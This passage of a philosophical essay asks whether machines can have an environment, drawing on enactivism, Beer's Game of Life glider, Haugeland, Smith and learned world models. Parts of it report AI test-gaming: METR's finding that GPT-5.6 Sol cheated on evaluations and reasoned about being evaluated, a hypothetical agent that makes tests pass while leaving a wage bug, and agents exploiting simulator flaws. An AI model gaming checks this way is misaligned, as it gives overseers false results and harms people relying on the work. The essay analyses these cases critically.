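Even if every step holds, the argument may not give us an environment in the phenomenological sense. It explains how sugar can be good for a bacterium and how the bacterium can regulate itself accordingly, but not whether anything appears to the bacterium. Heidegger called even animals "poor in world", because he thought that they respond to things without taking them *as* anything. Bogotá (2024) argues in *Life, sense-making, and subjectivity* that the enactive conception of life and mind requires phenomenology, which suggests that biology alone cannot settle the question. The argument can still explain mattering, which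 the robots in the kitchen also seem to lack.

### What makes an agent

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) make similar demands of agents in *Defining Agency*. On their account, an agent must be an individual, be the active source of what it does, and regulate its activity according to norms. They complain that textbook definitions such as Russell and Norvig's rely on words like "perceiving" and "acting" without explaining them.

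A table, a lamp, a pen and a computer make up a workplace only for someone who works there. The parts of a clock are mechanically connected, but what belongs to it *as a clock* depends on people who want to know the time. Likewise, Barandiaran and colleagues think people usually call robots agents because their parts move as one unit and the whole does something useful. But not every individual can owe its unity to an observer, because each observer would then need another. Following Jonas, they hold that an artefact's identity depends on an observer in a way that an organism's does not.

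The condition on activity, interactional asymmetry, requires an agent to modulate its coupling with the environment from its own side. Coupling alone has no direction, so it would make the kitchen as much an agent as the robot. Barandiaran and colleagues considered measuring the asymmetry by which side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird steers with tiny movements of its wings while the wind supplies nearly all the energy. They also discuss the tremors of Parkinson's disease, which begin inside the patient but are not something the patient as a whole does, because a local mechanism drives them.

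The norms must belong to the agent too. A cell that pumps ions across its membrane can do this well or badly for its own continued existence, without anyone setting a standard for it. Barandiaran and colleagues think that even very simple precursors of cells can meet all three conditions. They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. They add that such an organisation need not be a living organism, so their definition allows for artificial agents in principle.

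### The glider

Living cells are too complicated for anyone to list everything that could happen to them. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Randall Beer (2014) studied the glider, a pattern simple enough for a complete list. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, takes place on a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off comes on if exactly three are. All other squares are off at the next step.

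A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells in a grid. It changes shape at each step, and after four steps it returns to its original shape, one cell further along a diagonal. Only the pattern moves across the grid. Beer treats it as a simple model of self-production because the states of its cells produce the next states, which keep the pattern going. He counts the ring of "off" cells around these five cells as part of the glider because the pattern would break up if they were on.

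In this wider sense, the glider is surrounded by another 24 cells. Each can be on or off, so its immediate surroundings have 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible states. Beer placed a glider in each of them and calculated the next step. Ignoring rotations and reflections, a glider has two shapes, which he calls the wedge and the rocket. The wedge survives in 72,440 of the states and the rocket in 22,496. Both survive in 1,148, so a glider can survive in 93,788 states in at least one of its shapes. The other 16,683,428 destroy it in either shape.

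The survivable disturbances fall into six classes according to what the glider does next:

| Class | Shape of the glider | Number of disturbances | What happens to the glider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Wedge | 8,320 | It continues as on an empty grid |
| Blue | Wedge | 21,112 | It stays a wedge and keeps its direction |
| Brown | Wedge | 8,192 | It becomes a rocket and reverses direction |
| Orange | Wedge | 34,816 | It becomes a rocket and reverses direction |
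| Grey | Rocket | 15,456 | It continues as on an empty grid |
| Green | Rocket | 7,040 | It stays a rocket and changes direction |

The brown and orange classes leave the rocket in different orientations. Beer could also derive the classes from what the glider needs to persist. In a brown disturbance, for instance, one "off" cell of the glider has three neighbours that are on and one neighbour outside the glider. The cell must stay off, but it would turn on if exactly three neighbours were on. So the outside neighbour must also be on, making four.

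Surviving one step does not guarantee surviving the next. Beer also put a wedge into each of the 72,440 surroundings that it can survive for one step, left the rest of the grid empty, and let the grid run. Only 4,458 of these gliders survived a second step, and 2,241 lasted beyond the tenth. When two gliders meet on an otherwise empty grid, either at least one of them breaks up or both continue unaffected.

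Beer calls the six classes the glider's Umwelt. The comparison with the tick partly holds. We can tell 16,777,216 surroundings apart, but they affect a surviving glider in only six ways, none of which corresponds to anything in our own environment, such as food or terrain. The classes follow from how the glider maintains itself, not from a choice Beer made.

But a list of survivable disturbances is not enough to make an environment, since we could also list the blows that a stone survives. Beer would reply that a stone does not produce itself. That is true, but then his argument depends on self-production rather than on the list. The tick's three cues also guide her to what she needs, while the glider cannot seek out the 93,788 disturbances it can survive or avoid the rest, which makes it more like the flame than the bacterium.

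Di Paolo makes the related objection that self-production gives only a norm of survival or destruction, and no sense in which things can be better or worse. Beer answers that the six classes leave the glider in different states, which affect what it can survive next, and so implicitly assign different values to its situation. The numbers partly support this. A wedge can survive more than three times as many disturbances as a rocket, so if every disturbance is equally likely, a blue disturbance, which leaves the glider a wedge, gives it better prospects at the next step than an orange one does. Yet the glider does nothing to bring about blue disturbances, or otherwise to respond to the difference in its prospects.

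Beer's later work supports the same conclusion. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, note that a moving glider's survival over its next steps also depends on a second ring of cells, further out, that it cannot sense. They deny that this rules out adaptivity in general, because an agent can respond to a substitute for the limit of its viability. Hunger, for example, lets an animal eat in time without sensing how close its cells are to dying, but the glider has no such substitute.

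Beer and colleagues also admit that the glider's identity depends partly on the observer. They count a glider as destroyed as soon as anything disrupts its organisation. If they allowed it to break up and immediately re-form, the limits of its survival would be different. So even in this simple case, the line between having an identity of one's own and being given one by an observer is less sharp than Jonas suggested.

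### An agent with a simulated body

The glider has something to lose but can't look after itself. Some artificial agents have the opposite combination. In *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents* (Pae, 2026), an agent moves around a grid of 15 by 15 squares and has a number u that stands for the condition of its body. Its sensors are more reliable towards the right of the grid, and its body does better towards the top. At each step,

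u(next) = 0.995 × u − 0.002 − 0.001 (if the agent moved) + 0.05 × A,

where A runs from about +0.5 in the top row to about −0.5 in the bottom row. The agent does not receive u itself. It gets a signal between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with u but hardly changes when u is very high or very low, and noisy hints about the neighbouring squares.

The agent receives no rewards. It learns to predict what it will observe and how its bodily condition would change if it kept repeating a given action. A separate part of the training teaches it to favour actions that it predicts will be good for its body. Pae calls this link between prediction and choice "conation", an old word for striving.

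Pae trained three groups of 30 agents. The first group was complete, and the second lacked conation. In the third, errors in predicting the body could not affect the slowly changing inner state that influences how an agent processes its observations. Late in training, the complete agents typically spent 69 per cent of their time in the top-right ninth of the grid, where both their sensors and their bodies did best. Agents without conation typically spent 38 per cent of their time there and visited the bottom third much more often. They had learned which actions were good for their bodies as well as the complete agents had, but this knowledge hardly affected what they did.

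In another test, Pae lowered u by 0.08 at each of 20 successive steps and then stopped. Afterwards, the slow inner state of complete agents still showed a clear trace, which changed how they processed identical observations. The trace was much weaker in agents whose slow state received no bodily errors. An illness can similarly change how someone takes things in after the fever has gone, although Pae does not claim that the agents are conscious.

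The agent predicts what is good for its body separately from acting on that prediction, which is a real advance over a robot that simply has a rule for low batteries. But the agent risks nothing. If it stood in the bottom row forever, u would fall towards −5.4, where the losses balance out, and stay there. No value of u ends the agent or stops it from learning and moving. Although u represents a body, the agent does not depend on it as a tick depends on blood.

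The direction of the striving also comes from the training. If Pae reversed the sign of the score that rates actions by their bodily effects, the same design would learn to head for the bottom. Pae insists that the agent's predictions about its body are not a disguised reward. That is fair for the predictions themselves, since agents without conation also make them and largely ignore them. But the step that turns them into a preference for the top, like the −1 for touching the chair leg, was written by the designer.

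Pae could try to fix this by deleting any agent whose u fell below −3, but Beer and colleagues would call that limit extrinsic, because someone imposes it on the system from outside. A glider's limits are intrinsic. The rules cover only single cells, and the conditions under which a glider dies follow from how its cells work together. Beer and colleagues say that very few models of individuals have intrinsic limits like these, while extrinsic limits are everywhere in the field.

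### A robot that looks after itself

A robot's need for charge is a real limit, not one that someone made up. Walter's tortoises stopped when their batteries ran out, and a robot vacuum cleaner that can't reach its charger will stop too. But a stopped robot stays intact, so its owner can carry it to the charger a month later and it will work as before.

Robots differ from animals in what activity does for them. A robot's work wears it out, so it will last longest in storage. An active animal that stops working starts to decompose, because its activity holds its body together. Being able to stop and start again doesn't by itself set robots apart, since tardigrades, animals up to about a millimetre long, can dry out, remain inactive for years and revive in water. Drying out is an exception, though, and a tardigrade's body has to prepare for it.

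A robot that replaces its own parts is closer to an animal, though how close depends on the parts. If it fetches new wheels from a shelf when the old ones wear down, it maintains itself in a useful sense, but it did not make the wheels, and its frame and circuits would last without any effort. A different robot might have joints, casing and circuits that would crumble within a week unless it kept rebuilding them from material it had to find and process. It might also search more widely as its supplies fell, and be impossible to restart once it had fallen apart. That robot would be autonomous, precarious and adaptive, and according to the enactive argument, a chair between it and its raw material would be an obstacle in the full sense.

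Such a robot might contain no carbon compounds. Some people would call it alive, as Maturana and Varela's definition would allow, and others would keep that word for cells and their descendants. The argument doesn't depend on this choice, because it requires a certain organisation, though the only clear examples of that organisation so far are living things.

Making a robot easier to destroy would not be enough. If an engineer fitted a device that melts the circuits when the battery runs flat, the robot would have something to lose, but the melting would be an added penalty unconnected to how the robot works. The robot would be better off without the device, whereas removing a part from a tick cannot free it from its dependence on blood.

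### Whose need is it?

Where a need comes from doesn't settle whose it is. Nöth could still object that the crumbling robot's needs came from outside, since an engineer would have designed it too. But breeders produced the pug, with its short muzzle and difficulty keeping cool, and heat would still be bad for pugs if every breeder lost interest tomorrow. A flat battery in a robot vacuum cleaner is different, because it would be hard to say what was bad about it if everyone stopped caring about clean floors. On this test, the crumbling robot's need for material is its own, because a shortage would threaten the robot even if nobody still wanted anything from it.

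The enactive view derives norms from how a system maintains itself now, whereas teleological theories of representation derive purposes from a history of selection, learning or design. A chance copy of the crumbling robot would have no such history, but its need for material would be as real as the original's from the start.

It is harder to explain why staying in existence should be the source of everything that matters. Honeybees usually die from stinging an intruder to defend the hive, and people give up their lives for their children. Enactive thinkers can reply that an organism's own survival is only the most basic thing at stake. Some extend the account to habits, which also persist only as long as someone keeps practising them. But if that kind of precariousness is enough, metabolism is only one way of having something at stake, and a machine might have another.

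The fourth step, from being able to fare well or badly to being able to perish, is also open to doubt. We can imagine an indestructible creature in constant pain, which would still have reason to move away from whatever hurts it. Pain may well exist because it helped animals to survive, but that doesn't show that it would stop mattering to a creature that could not die.

So the enactive argument does not prove that only living or perishable things can have an environment. Its strength is that it explains how something can be good or bad for a system without a designer or observer deciding that it is, as starvation is bad for a tick. Anyone who thinks a machine can have an environment without being precarious needs another explanation of how things can be good or bad for the machine, and a number that the designer has labelled "body" does not provide one.

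## Must an agent care whether it gets the world right?

An agent can have things at stake other than survival. A chess player may be upset about losing a rook even though the loss doesn't threaten her life. John Haugeland, a philosopher who studied under Dreyfus, thought that directedness depends on having a stake in getting things right. On his account, an agent is directed at objects only if it holds itself to standards that the objects could fail to meet, and acts when they fail.

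Haugeland called the intentionality of things like shopping lists "derivative" because it comes from people, and he called intentionality that does not come from anything else "original". In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he said that explaining original intentionality comes down to explaining how anyone can be right or wrong about things in a way that depends on the things themselves. The false mark on the robot vacuum cleaner's map raised the same problem.

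### What it takes to see a rook

Haugeland's main example comes from his essay "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), which the paper *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes at length and criticises. Someone who has never heard of chess can see and pick up a piece of wood shaped like a tower, but they don't see a rook. A salt cellar can replace the piece if it goes missing, so the shape doesn't make it a rook. A rook moves any distance along a row or column and cannot jump over other pieces. To see something as a rook, a person must at least partly understand what it can and cannot do.

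Haugeland distinguishes two kinds of skill in playing chess. A player uses mundane skills to recognise the pieces, see which squares they are on and move them. She uses constitutive skills to tell whether what she finds on the board agrees with the standards that make the game chess. Each kind depends on the other, because she can't check a rook's move without recognising the rook, and without the standards there would be no rooks to recognise.

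Suppose a chess player leaves the board and returns to find a white rook in the middle, with all eight white pawns still on their starting squares. White's rooks start behind those pawns. Pawns never move backwards and rooks cannot jump, so no legal moves could produce this position. Haugeland would call it conceivable but not possible, because players could recognise it if it occurred, but the standards rule it out. He thinks every domain of objects needs such an "excluded zone", because if players couldn't recognise a violation, the standards would have nothing to exclude.

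Seeing the rook there conflicts with seeing the pawns only because the player also insists that rooks don't jump. So she looks again to check whether the rook is black and only looked pale under the lamp, or whether she miscounted the pawns and one column is open. If the pieces are where they seem to be, she can ask whether a sleeve knocked the rook there or her opponent cheated, and put it back. If she cannot restore a legal position, she has to give up the game. She can't ignore the conflict and play on, because then the rook would be only a piece of wood that turns up in various places.

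Nothing has blocked her hand, but something has counted against her account of the board. Constraint therefore has a second role. The rook and the pawns together limit what she can consistently believe, as a locked door limits where a person can go. Haugeland says that findings can "gang up" on one that doesn't fit. If a hiker takes an animal across a field for a deer, and then sees a cow from three closer positions, the three later findings count against the first. On a simple causal theory, her first response might have meant "deer or distant cow" and been true. For Haugeland it was a mistake, because the hiker holds that deer do not turn into cows.

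Agreement among people can't replace such standards. If everyone in a town started greeting each other by bowing, bowing would be the greeting there, and they couldn't all be wrong about it. But they could all be wrong about whether an animal is a deer. Haugeland thought any account of objectivity had to allow for this kind of shared mistake.

### How firmly to hold a standard

A standard rules nothing out if people drop it at the first sign of trouble. If the hiker decided that deer sometimes turn into cows, she could no longer learn from a closer look that she had been wrong. But someone who never gave up a standard would be just as hard to correct.

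When observations have conflicted with a theory, astronomers have sometimes kept the theory and sometimes replaced it. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and looked for something they had missed, and in 1846 they found Neptune, whose pull explained the difference. Mercury's orbit also differed from the predictions, so some astronomers looked for another unseen planet, but there wasn't one. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a different theory of gravitation.

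Haugeland distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. Ordinary responsibility means caring whether theory and observation agree, and working to remove conflicts between them. A deeper kind means facing the possibility that the whole framework must be abandoned. He connects the deeper kind with what Heidegger called anxiety, and thinks original intentionality requires at least some people to be capable of it some of the time.

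*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland makes the standards themselves impossible to get wrong. He says that changing them changes the game, and that objects that break them "annihilate themselves" as the objects they were. In the paper's example, all cats turn out always to have been robots. On Haugeland's account, there would never have been any cats. It is more natural to say that there were cats and that we were wrong to think they were animals. Similarly, Mercury did not stop being a planet when astronomers gave up Newton's theory.

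The objection is right, but Haugeland can accept it and keep most of his account. An agent still has to hold its standards firmly enough for a surprise to count as a problem, but it also has to accept that the standards themselves could be wrong.

Pedersen's *Giving a Damn*, a review of essays on Haugeland, reports that the philosopher Bennett Helm sees another gap. A chess player could escape any criticism by announcing that she has committed herself to different rules, under which rooks can jump. Helm concludes that people must also be answerable to one another. This seems right for chess, because people make the rules. It is less obvious for a castaway who predicts the tides, because a flooded camp can show her that she was wrong even if nobody else is there to correct her.

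### "Computers don't give a damn"

Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the "trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn", a line that the Topos Institute (2025) traces to his essay "Understanding Natural Language". He was writing about programs for understanding stories and conversations. According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, he meant that computers have no sense of self, and so no sense that an experience could enlarge or diminish them. A reader who has been humiliated understands a story about humiliation partly through a sense of what it would be like to be humiliated again.

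*Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies the complaint to large language models, arguing that understanding requires the care that opens a world and the capacity to take responsibility. Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) ties the complaint to mortality. It says that people have to get things right or they die, whereas computers don't care where their next hour of electricity comes from. This brings Haugeland closer to the enactive argument about survival than he was. As Pedersen explains, Haugeland used "death" for the collapse of a way of understanding things, after which a person cannot go on as before. An astronomer could go through such a collapse and still live for many years.

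In the interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland argues that computers cannot take responsibility. People can choose whether to follow the rules others give them, but a computer can't refuse to execute the program with the highest priority. He anticipates the reply that a person who refuses an order on grounds of conscience is also following a higher-priority rule, and calls that reply absurd and "even vile".

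But Haugeland undermines this argument in the same interview, when he discusses John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined sitting in a room and following English instructions for handling Chinese symbols. He would produce fluent replies without understanding any Chinese, and he concluded that a computer wouldn't understand it either. Haugeland answers that nobody claimed the processor would understand Chinese. The claim was about the whole system, and Searle is only one part of it. By the same reasoning, we can infer little about a system from the fact that its processor cannot refuse an instruction. A language model can turn down a user's request while every chip in the data centre does exactly what its program requires. A person's neurons don't refuse anything either. This doesn't settle whether the model takes responsibility for its refusal, but the way the chips work doesn't rule it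 out.

### Smith on reckoning and judgment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith extended Haugeland's complaint to machines that learn. In the talk abstract *Reckoning and Judgment*, he describes reckoning as the calculative rationality at which computers excel, and counts both older rule-based programs and deep learning as examples. He contrasts it with judgment, which the University of Toronto describes as deliberative thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action.

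Judgment requires an agent to defer to the world over its own representation of it. Suppose a satnav shows a bridge that a flood has destroyed. The driver sees the gap and brakes. In Smith's terms, she is concerned with the road and not merely with the picture of it. She can distinguish how things appear on the screen from how they are, and when the two differ, she goes by the road because what happens matters to her.

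Smith thinks people should do more than correct single facts. They "register" the world when they take it to consist of certain kinds of things, and they should be willing to revise those kinds if they don't fit the world. For example, a hospital form may allow only "yes" or "no" under "allergic to penicillin". If a patient once had a mild rash after taking penicillin as a child, a good doctor notices that neither answer fits and that the form is the problem. Smith avoids the trouble with Haugeland's standards here because he expects people to correct their categories as well as their facts.

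An agent can only defer to something it could have got wrong. Drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) mentions Smith's earlier idea that representing happens in a "middle distance" between direct causal coupling and total irrelevance. A robot pressed against its charger is coupled to it and doesn't need to represent where the charger is. If the robot is in the hallway, it has to steer by a stored position for the charger, which may be out of date.

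A system can learn from examples without being corrected against the world itself. A network that learns to recognise cats adjusts to the labels on its training photographs, so if someone has labelled a fox as a cat, training moves the network towards calling that fox a cat. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* reports that Smith classes what such networks do as reckoning because the outcome means nothing to them.

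The point about labels does not apply to a robot that learns by driving into chair legs, because the collisions correct it. To deny that this robot has judgment, Smith has to claim that being right doesn't matter to it. This is Haugeland's complaint again, and it doesn't follow from the fact that the robot calculates.

### Dogs and babies

Making directedness depend on commitment to standards seems to exclude too much. A dog goes back to where it buried a bone, digs, finds nothing and tries a little further along. Most people would say that it was looking for the bone and had the place wrong, although it has no theory to defend.

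Babies are a harder case for Haugeland. *Core Physical Knowledge and the Marks of Thought* describes how the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argued that babies perceive and reason about objects, based mostly on experiments that measure where they look. In such experiments, babies typically look longer at a ball that seems to have passed through a solid shelf than at one the shelf stopped. They seem to have something like an excluded zone long before anyone could hold them responsible for anything.

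Haugeland replies by limiting his claim. He told Pagondiotis that responsibility is required for the kind of original intentionality that, as far as we know, only humans have. This leaves room for another kind in animals. The philosopher Joseph Rouse, in the essays that Pedersen reviews, calls the animal kind "narcissistic", because an animal is directed at things as they bear on its own needs. People can also be open to what a thing is apart from any use they have for it, and let it change their sense of what is possible. Haugeland could say that a baby who looks longer is showing surprise but does not yet insist on an explanation.

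The reply saves Haugeland's account by narrowing it. If the dog is directed at its bone without caring about truth, then an agent needs to care about truth only to be directed at things as objects that are what they are whatever anyone needs or thinks. The dog also has an environment in Uexküll's sense, with food and dangers in it. So a machine that failed Haugeland's test would lack something that people have, but it might still have what the dog has. Passing the test would matter a great deal, because the machine would be answering to things themselves.

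### Repairing a program or passing its tests

Suppose a programmer asks two AI agents to repair a program that calculates wages. She has ten automatic tests that compare its results with the correct amounts, and three of them fail. One agent finds that the program rounds too early and corrects it, so all ten tests pass. The other also gets all ten to pass but leaves the error in place, so some employees will still get the wrong pay. The first agent treated the failed tests as a sign that something was wrong with the program, as the chess player treated the stray rook, while the second treated them as the only thing that had to change.

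This difference made it hard for METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half of the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test set-up or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

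When METR counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. The estimate depends heavily on whether passing the check counts as doing the task.

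GPT-5.6 Sol could cheat and still give a damn, as people do. A chess player who moves a rook while the opponent is away knows what a rook is and cares about winning. To cheat on a test, an agent also has to get something right about the test, which is as much a part of its task environment as the program is. Cheating is evidence about which standard an agent puts first, and training that rewards passing tests could teach a model to put passing first. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. An agent that cheats under one wording and repairs the program under another has a weak commitment to calculating wages correctly, but this doesn't show that nothing could matter to it.

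Machines also correct themselves. Coding agents regularly run the code they have written, read the error message and revise the code, sometimes changing their first diagnosis of the problem. A much simpler machine can do something that looks like what Haugeland's test requires. Suppose a robot measures the distance from its charger to the kitchen door four times and gets 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 7.0 metres. The average is 3.25 metres, more than a metre from every reading. But if the robot's program assumes that the charger stays in one place and that most readings are nearly right, it can use the median, 2.05 metres, and reject the reading of 7.0 because a charger that hasn't moved can't fit both that reading and the other three.

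But if someone moved the charger just before the last reading, the robot has rejected the only reading that is still correct. A person who cared where the charger was would go and look. An engineer could make the robot do that too, and even let it revise its assumption that chargers stay put. The robot would then meet more of Haugeland's conditions, though nobody would say that taking the median had by itself given it a stake in the truth.

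Self-correction is also hard to interpret because an agent that wants to pass a check and an agent that wants to be right will make the same corrections as long as the check is accurate. They act differently only when the check is wrong. Suppose one of the programmer's ten tests expects the wrong wage. An agent that keeps the correct calculation, lets the test fail and reports the fault has put correct wages above its score. That is better evidence that it cares about being right than any number of passed tests, especially if it does the same in unfamiliar tasks and when it has no sign that anyone is watching.

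Even this evidence is open to doubt, because a developer could reward models for reporting faulty tests, which would make reporting them another way to score well. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation itself, and similarly says it might worry more if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

People learn honesty through rewards as well. Parents praise a child for owning up, and we don't think this makes the adult's honesty fake. We judge it by whether the person stays honest when they lose something by it. We can see whether a machine gives up a higher score to get the wages right, but to call that a sacrifice, we would already have to know that the score, or anything else, matters to it.

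## Can a simulated world oppose an agent as a real one does?

An agent can only find out that it was wrong if something contradicts it, as a chair leg can when the agent drives into it in a real kitchen. But developers train many agents in simulated worlds, which are cheaper and safer than real ones. In these worlds, a computer works out what happens when an agent hits a chair, so what the agent comes up against depends on where the simulation came from.

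### Who sets the limits?

Programmers set the limits of a hand-written simulation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells how Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among simulated boxes, walls and ramps. At first the space had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for ever. After the researchers enclosed the space, the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made it pass through the boundary, so the seekers couldn't use it. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. A child can't move a real box this way, but the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground.

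The agents could not change the simulator's code. They discovered that the simulator lacked limits its designers had taken for granted because real rooms have them.

In a learned simulator, the limits come from recordings. A network trains on videos until it can predict the next image from the earlier ones and from what the player or robot has just done. Walls stop people in the images it generates because they did so in the videos, without anyone writing a rule that walls are solid. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates worlds of this kind. In *SIMA 2* (2025), researchers placed an agent in realistic streets and landscapes from Genie 3. The agent had trained only in video games and research simulations, but in these unscored demonstrations it found its way to the places they named.

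An agent can also train inside its own world model, learning from the results the model predicts. The limits it meets are then in a part of itself. If success in imagination could also change the model, the agent could get what it wanted by coming to predict it, as in Sartre's dream, where wishing is no different from acting. Developers can prevent this by training the model first and keeping it fixed while the agent practises. The part that chooses actions then can't remove the limits, so by the engineers' rule the model belongs to that part's task environment, although it is inside the agent.

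### The fireballs that went out

A fixed model can still be wrong, and an experiment in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) showed what an agent may do with the errors. It used a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player must dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 over 100 games.

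Their agent had three parts. One network compressed each image into 64 numbers. A second network took these numbers, the latest action and its own memory of the game so far, and estimated probabilities for the next 64 numbers and the probability that the player would die. The third part, the controller, chose the actions. It had 1,088 adjustable numbers, compared with about six million in the two networks combined.

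The researchers recorded 10,000 games with random actions and trained the two networks on them. They then disconnected the game and let the second network supply everything that happened. An evolutionary search tried many controllers in this imagined game and kept varying the ones that survived longest. Finally, they put the winning controller into the actual game.

In early attempts, the controller found a way of moving that sometimes kept the monsters from shooting. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. Neither is possible in Doom, but the model only approximated the game and couldn't even keep track of how many monsters there were. The search for high scores also led the controller into situations that were rare in the random games and that the model predicted poorly. In addition, the controller received the second network's memory as an input,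 as if a human player could read the game's internal data while playing.

Ha and Schmidhuber made this kind of cheating harder by adding randomness. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes how the model picks between possible outcomes. If there are two outcomes and the model gives one of them the probability p, it will pick that one with probability

p^(1/τ) / (p^(1/τ) + (1 − p)^(1/τ)).

Suppose the model gives a new fireball a probability of 5 per cent. At a temperature of 1, fireballs appear 5 per cent of the time. At 1.15 this rises to 7.2 per cent, and at 0.1 it falls to about one in six trillion. Higher temperatures also make the fireballs' paths less predictable. The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the actual game, with these average scores and their spread:

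| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller was almost perfect in the model but slightly worse than random in the game. The model's monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the controller did, so it hardly needed to cheat and didn't learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, there were plenty of fireballs. A trick for putting them out works only if the model continues in one particular way, so it fails when the continuation varies, whereas dodging still works. At 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the controller learned less, although its results in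 the actual game also varied less.

The best temperature was 1.15, although the model is more faithful at 1.00, where it uses the probabilities it has learned. At 1.15 it exaggerates the uncertainty, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. The controller benefited from obstacles it couldn't make disappear, even though they were less like the real ones. Only the last column of the table shows that 1.15 was a good choice. Someone who had seen only the scores in the model would have chosen 0.10.

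### Learned worlds since 2025

Learned models have become far better since then. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recordings and from practice in its own model, without playing the game during training. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The design kept the agent close to what the recordings covered. Practice runs started from recorded situations, the agent was penalised for departing from the behaviour it had learned by imitation, and the model stayed fixed. Hafner and colleagues note that the model can also keep changing during practice, but this takes more computation, and the model must continue its training in prediction at the same time.

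Practice in learned worlds can help physical robots too. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), robots got better at four tasks, including stacking cups and packing a box, by training partly on attempts simulated by a learned model. With a model that followed the robot's actions more faithfully, the final success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher than with an older model. Each rate comes from 25 trials, so the difference is three to six successes per task.

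But the weakness of 2018 persists. For *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of robots succeeding at a task and altered the actions, for example by loosening the grip or letting go too soon. They carried out the altered actions to see which failed, then used released world models to predict the results. One model predicted success for 79 per cent of 484 failed attempts. In tests with a physical arm, a model trained further on only successful attempts predicted something close to success for 90 per cent of the failures.

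Further training on the altered actions and their true results reduced these figures to about 38 per cent, averaged over four training runs, and 33 per cent. This shows that the models' tendency to predict success came largely from their data. But making a model predict failure more often isn't enough, because an agent can learn as little from a world where every action fails as from one where every action succeeds. On one set of tasks, the released model rated only 2.5 per cent of failures as successes, but it also rated nearly all of the successes as failures.

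The toy kitchen shows how a robot can come to prefer a failing action. Suppose it learns its model from runs steered by a careful person who always turned when the robot was blocked. The model has no examples of driving on against the chair leg, so it assumes that this works like driving anywhere else, with an 80 per cent chance of a clean patch of floor. In the model, a robot that always drives, blocked or not, can then expect a total reward V, where

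V = 0.8 × (1 + V) + 0.1 × (−1 + V) + 0.1 × 0,

so V = 7. Turning when blocked gives only 6 from an open floor, as before, so the robot learns to drive on. In the actual kitchen, it pushes against the leg and loses a point at every step. The recordings contained chair legs, but never what a leg does to a robot that keeps pushing.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks two behaviours in the opposite order from the world, as happens here with driving on and turning. The paper proves that if an agent can choose from a wide enough range of behaviours, any model that ranks them at all, but not exactly as the world does, reverses at least one pair. The reversal may be small, and training may not find it. The paper also derives how far ahead an agent can safely plan under a definition of exploitability that allows some tolerance.

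Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, found that a world model's errors were concentrated where its training data were thin. For example, a model might show an unfamiliar maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training. In the game Pong, a ball that had gone out of play might jump back in. As few as 50 runs in a new task environment were enough to adapt the model to it.

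Many agents rely on imagination only briefly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes a common method in which the agent plans several steps, takes only the first, observes what happened and plans again. With this method, the kitchen robot would detect that it was still blocked, but if its model stayed the same, it would decide to drive on again. To get free, it has to use the leg's resistance to correct its model of what driving does, as well as its estimate of where it is.

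### Are virtual obstacles real?

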